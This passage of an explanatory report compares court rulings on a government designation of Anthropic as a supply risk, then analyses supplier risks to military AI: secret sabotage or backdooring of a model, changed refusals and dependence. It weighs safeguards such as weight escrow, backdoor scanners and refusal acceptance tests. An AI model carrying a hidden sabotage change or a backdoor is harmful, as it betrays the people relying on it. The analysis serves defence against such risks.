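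The different wording of the laws explains how one designation could be blocked and the other left in place, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial cause of the designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection. Both courts relied on the Department's continued negotiations. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that because officials kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published its views on AI safety, they could not have been punishing those views. Lin noted that officials were still seeking a deal after the designation, and concluded that they could not have been punishing the company's position on the contract.

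Anthropic's refusal of a contract term probably set off the designation, since Hegseth's ultimatum concerned that term. But the company's public statements also seem to have contributed, because Michael's memorandum lists its behaviour in the press among the reasons.

The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no reason not to let Anthropic respond first, and thought a response would have cleared up the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth needed to act quickly, citing the war with Iran, which began within days. Even so, the Department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

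Both rulings stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA designation as binding even though Lin has blocked the other designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such petitions usually have little chance of success, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve the odds.

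Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines to. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

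### Sabotage, refusal and dependence

A supplier might secretly sabotage a model, openly train it to refuse certain tasks, or become too hard to replace. The Department's case against Anthropic mixed these risks together, although they require different precautions and only some of them have much to do with Anthropic in particular.

The supplier of any closed model could sabotage it, because the customer doesn't control the training. The government singled out Anthropic on grounds of trust, arguing that the company might secretly alter a future model to reflect its "moral and policy judgments". A company with strong moral objections has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent one lacks, but a saboteur would usually do better to accept every contract term and avoid attention.

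Suppose that one supplier in 1,000 would sabotage its model. If saboteurs quarrel openly with their customers half as often as honest suppliers do, the chance that a quarrelling supplier is a saboteur falls to about one in 2,000. If saboteurs' convictions make them quarrel five times as often as honest suppliers, it rises to about one in 200. There are no data on which assumption is closer to the truth, and the government identified no sign that Anthropic had planned sabotage.

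Anthropic's model was not necessarily the most likely to refuse requests openly, even though the company would not accept "all lawful uses" when OpenAI and xAI did. Anthropic's two exceptions existed only in the contract, whereas OpenAI also has filters. Open refusal is also much easier to prepare for than sabotage, because the customer can test the disputed requests on the model before relying on it.

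A customer can become dependent on any closed model. Claude had been the only model on the Department's classified systems, and the six-month phase-out suggests it was hard to replace. Lin took Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as a sign that he didn't really fear the company, but a customer that distrusts a supplier it can't do without might well threaten both to exclude and to compel it. A bankruptcy, a takeover or a decision to stop supporting an old version could have left the Department in the same position without any dispute about ethics.

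The war in Ukraine had already shown that a supplier's decision can affect a battle. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, guiding them through Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this account. Starlink had not covered the area, and Musk had refused an emergency request to extend it. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

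SpaceX runs Starlink day to day, so it can decide during a battle where the service works. Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. A supplier that can update its model's filters at any time, as OpenAI can, has control closer to SpaceX's.

### Reducing the supplier's hold

Buying from several suppliers is the most direct protection against dependence on any one of them. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of dropping out in a given year, and the causes are independent, the chance that both drop out in the same year is 0.25%. But the causes may not be independent, because both models may run in the same cloud company's data centres, or engineers at both firms may object to the same work.

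A second model is also little use in an emergency unless the Department has already approved it, connected it to the right data and trained staff to use it. Much of that work costs the same for a spare model as for the main one. GenAI.mil has offered models from three suppliers since August 2026, but this doesn't give the Department a spare for secret work.

The Department could also secure the right to keep a model's *weights* (its parameters). Claude Gov already ran on systems beyond Anthropic's reach, so the legal right to keep using the model was a bigger problem than possession of the file. Under an *escrow* arrangement, a neutral third party would hold a copy of the weights and release it if the supplier withdrew or went bankrupt. Access to the weights would also let the Department run backdoor scanners that need the model's files.

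Holding Claude's weights would not make the Department self-sufficient. Without the original training data and code, its engineers could fine-tune the model but would struggle to build a successor. Fine-tuning might remove an unwanted refusal, but it might also weaken useful ones. Every extra copy of the weights also gives a thief another chance to gain white-box access. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Department needs to be able to modify and upgrade its AI systems, but its strategy for acquiring rights over them is conflicted. A supplier may charge a great deal for such rights or refuse to sell them, because the weights are among its most valuable property.

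Acceptance tests work best for detecting refusals. The Department could give the old and new versions of a model the same 3,000 realistic requests. If the old version refused 30 and the new one 60, the difference would be unlikely to be chance, which typically produces a gap of only about nine. Officials could then keep the old version until the supplier had explained the change. The tests should include the requests that matter most in a crisis. Since Anthropic neither runs these tests nor sees the requests, the Department could include sensitive ones without revealing its plans.

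A contract could also require the supplier to give notice of any change to a model's refusals, and to keep supporting the old version for several months after delivering a new one. If the supplier runs a filter, the same duty should apply to it, because a change to the filter can block requests even when there is no new model to test. The contract could also name one official to receive any objection, so that the Department wouldn't have to guess the supplier's intentions from a remark to another contractor. Requiring notice would not protect against a saboteur, who would not report the harmful change.

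Lin found no sign that the Department had seriously considered less intrusive measures. According to the National Law Review post, the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow, expensive and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. However, the Department could have kept the approved version of Claude Gov while it looked for a replacement, without reviewing every system first. It planned something similar when it allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude.

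The government told the District Court that its ordinary contract powers were not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to address it. But the problem is real, because a contractor may build Claude or any other model into its own product and later switch to a version the Department has never tested. The Department could require contractors to name the model and version they use and to report any change before delivery.
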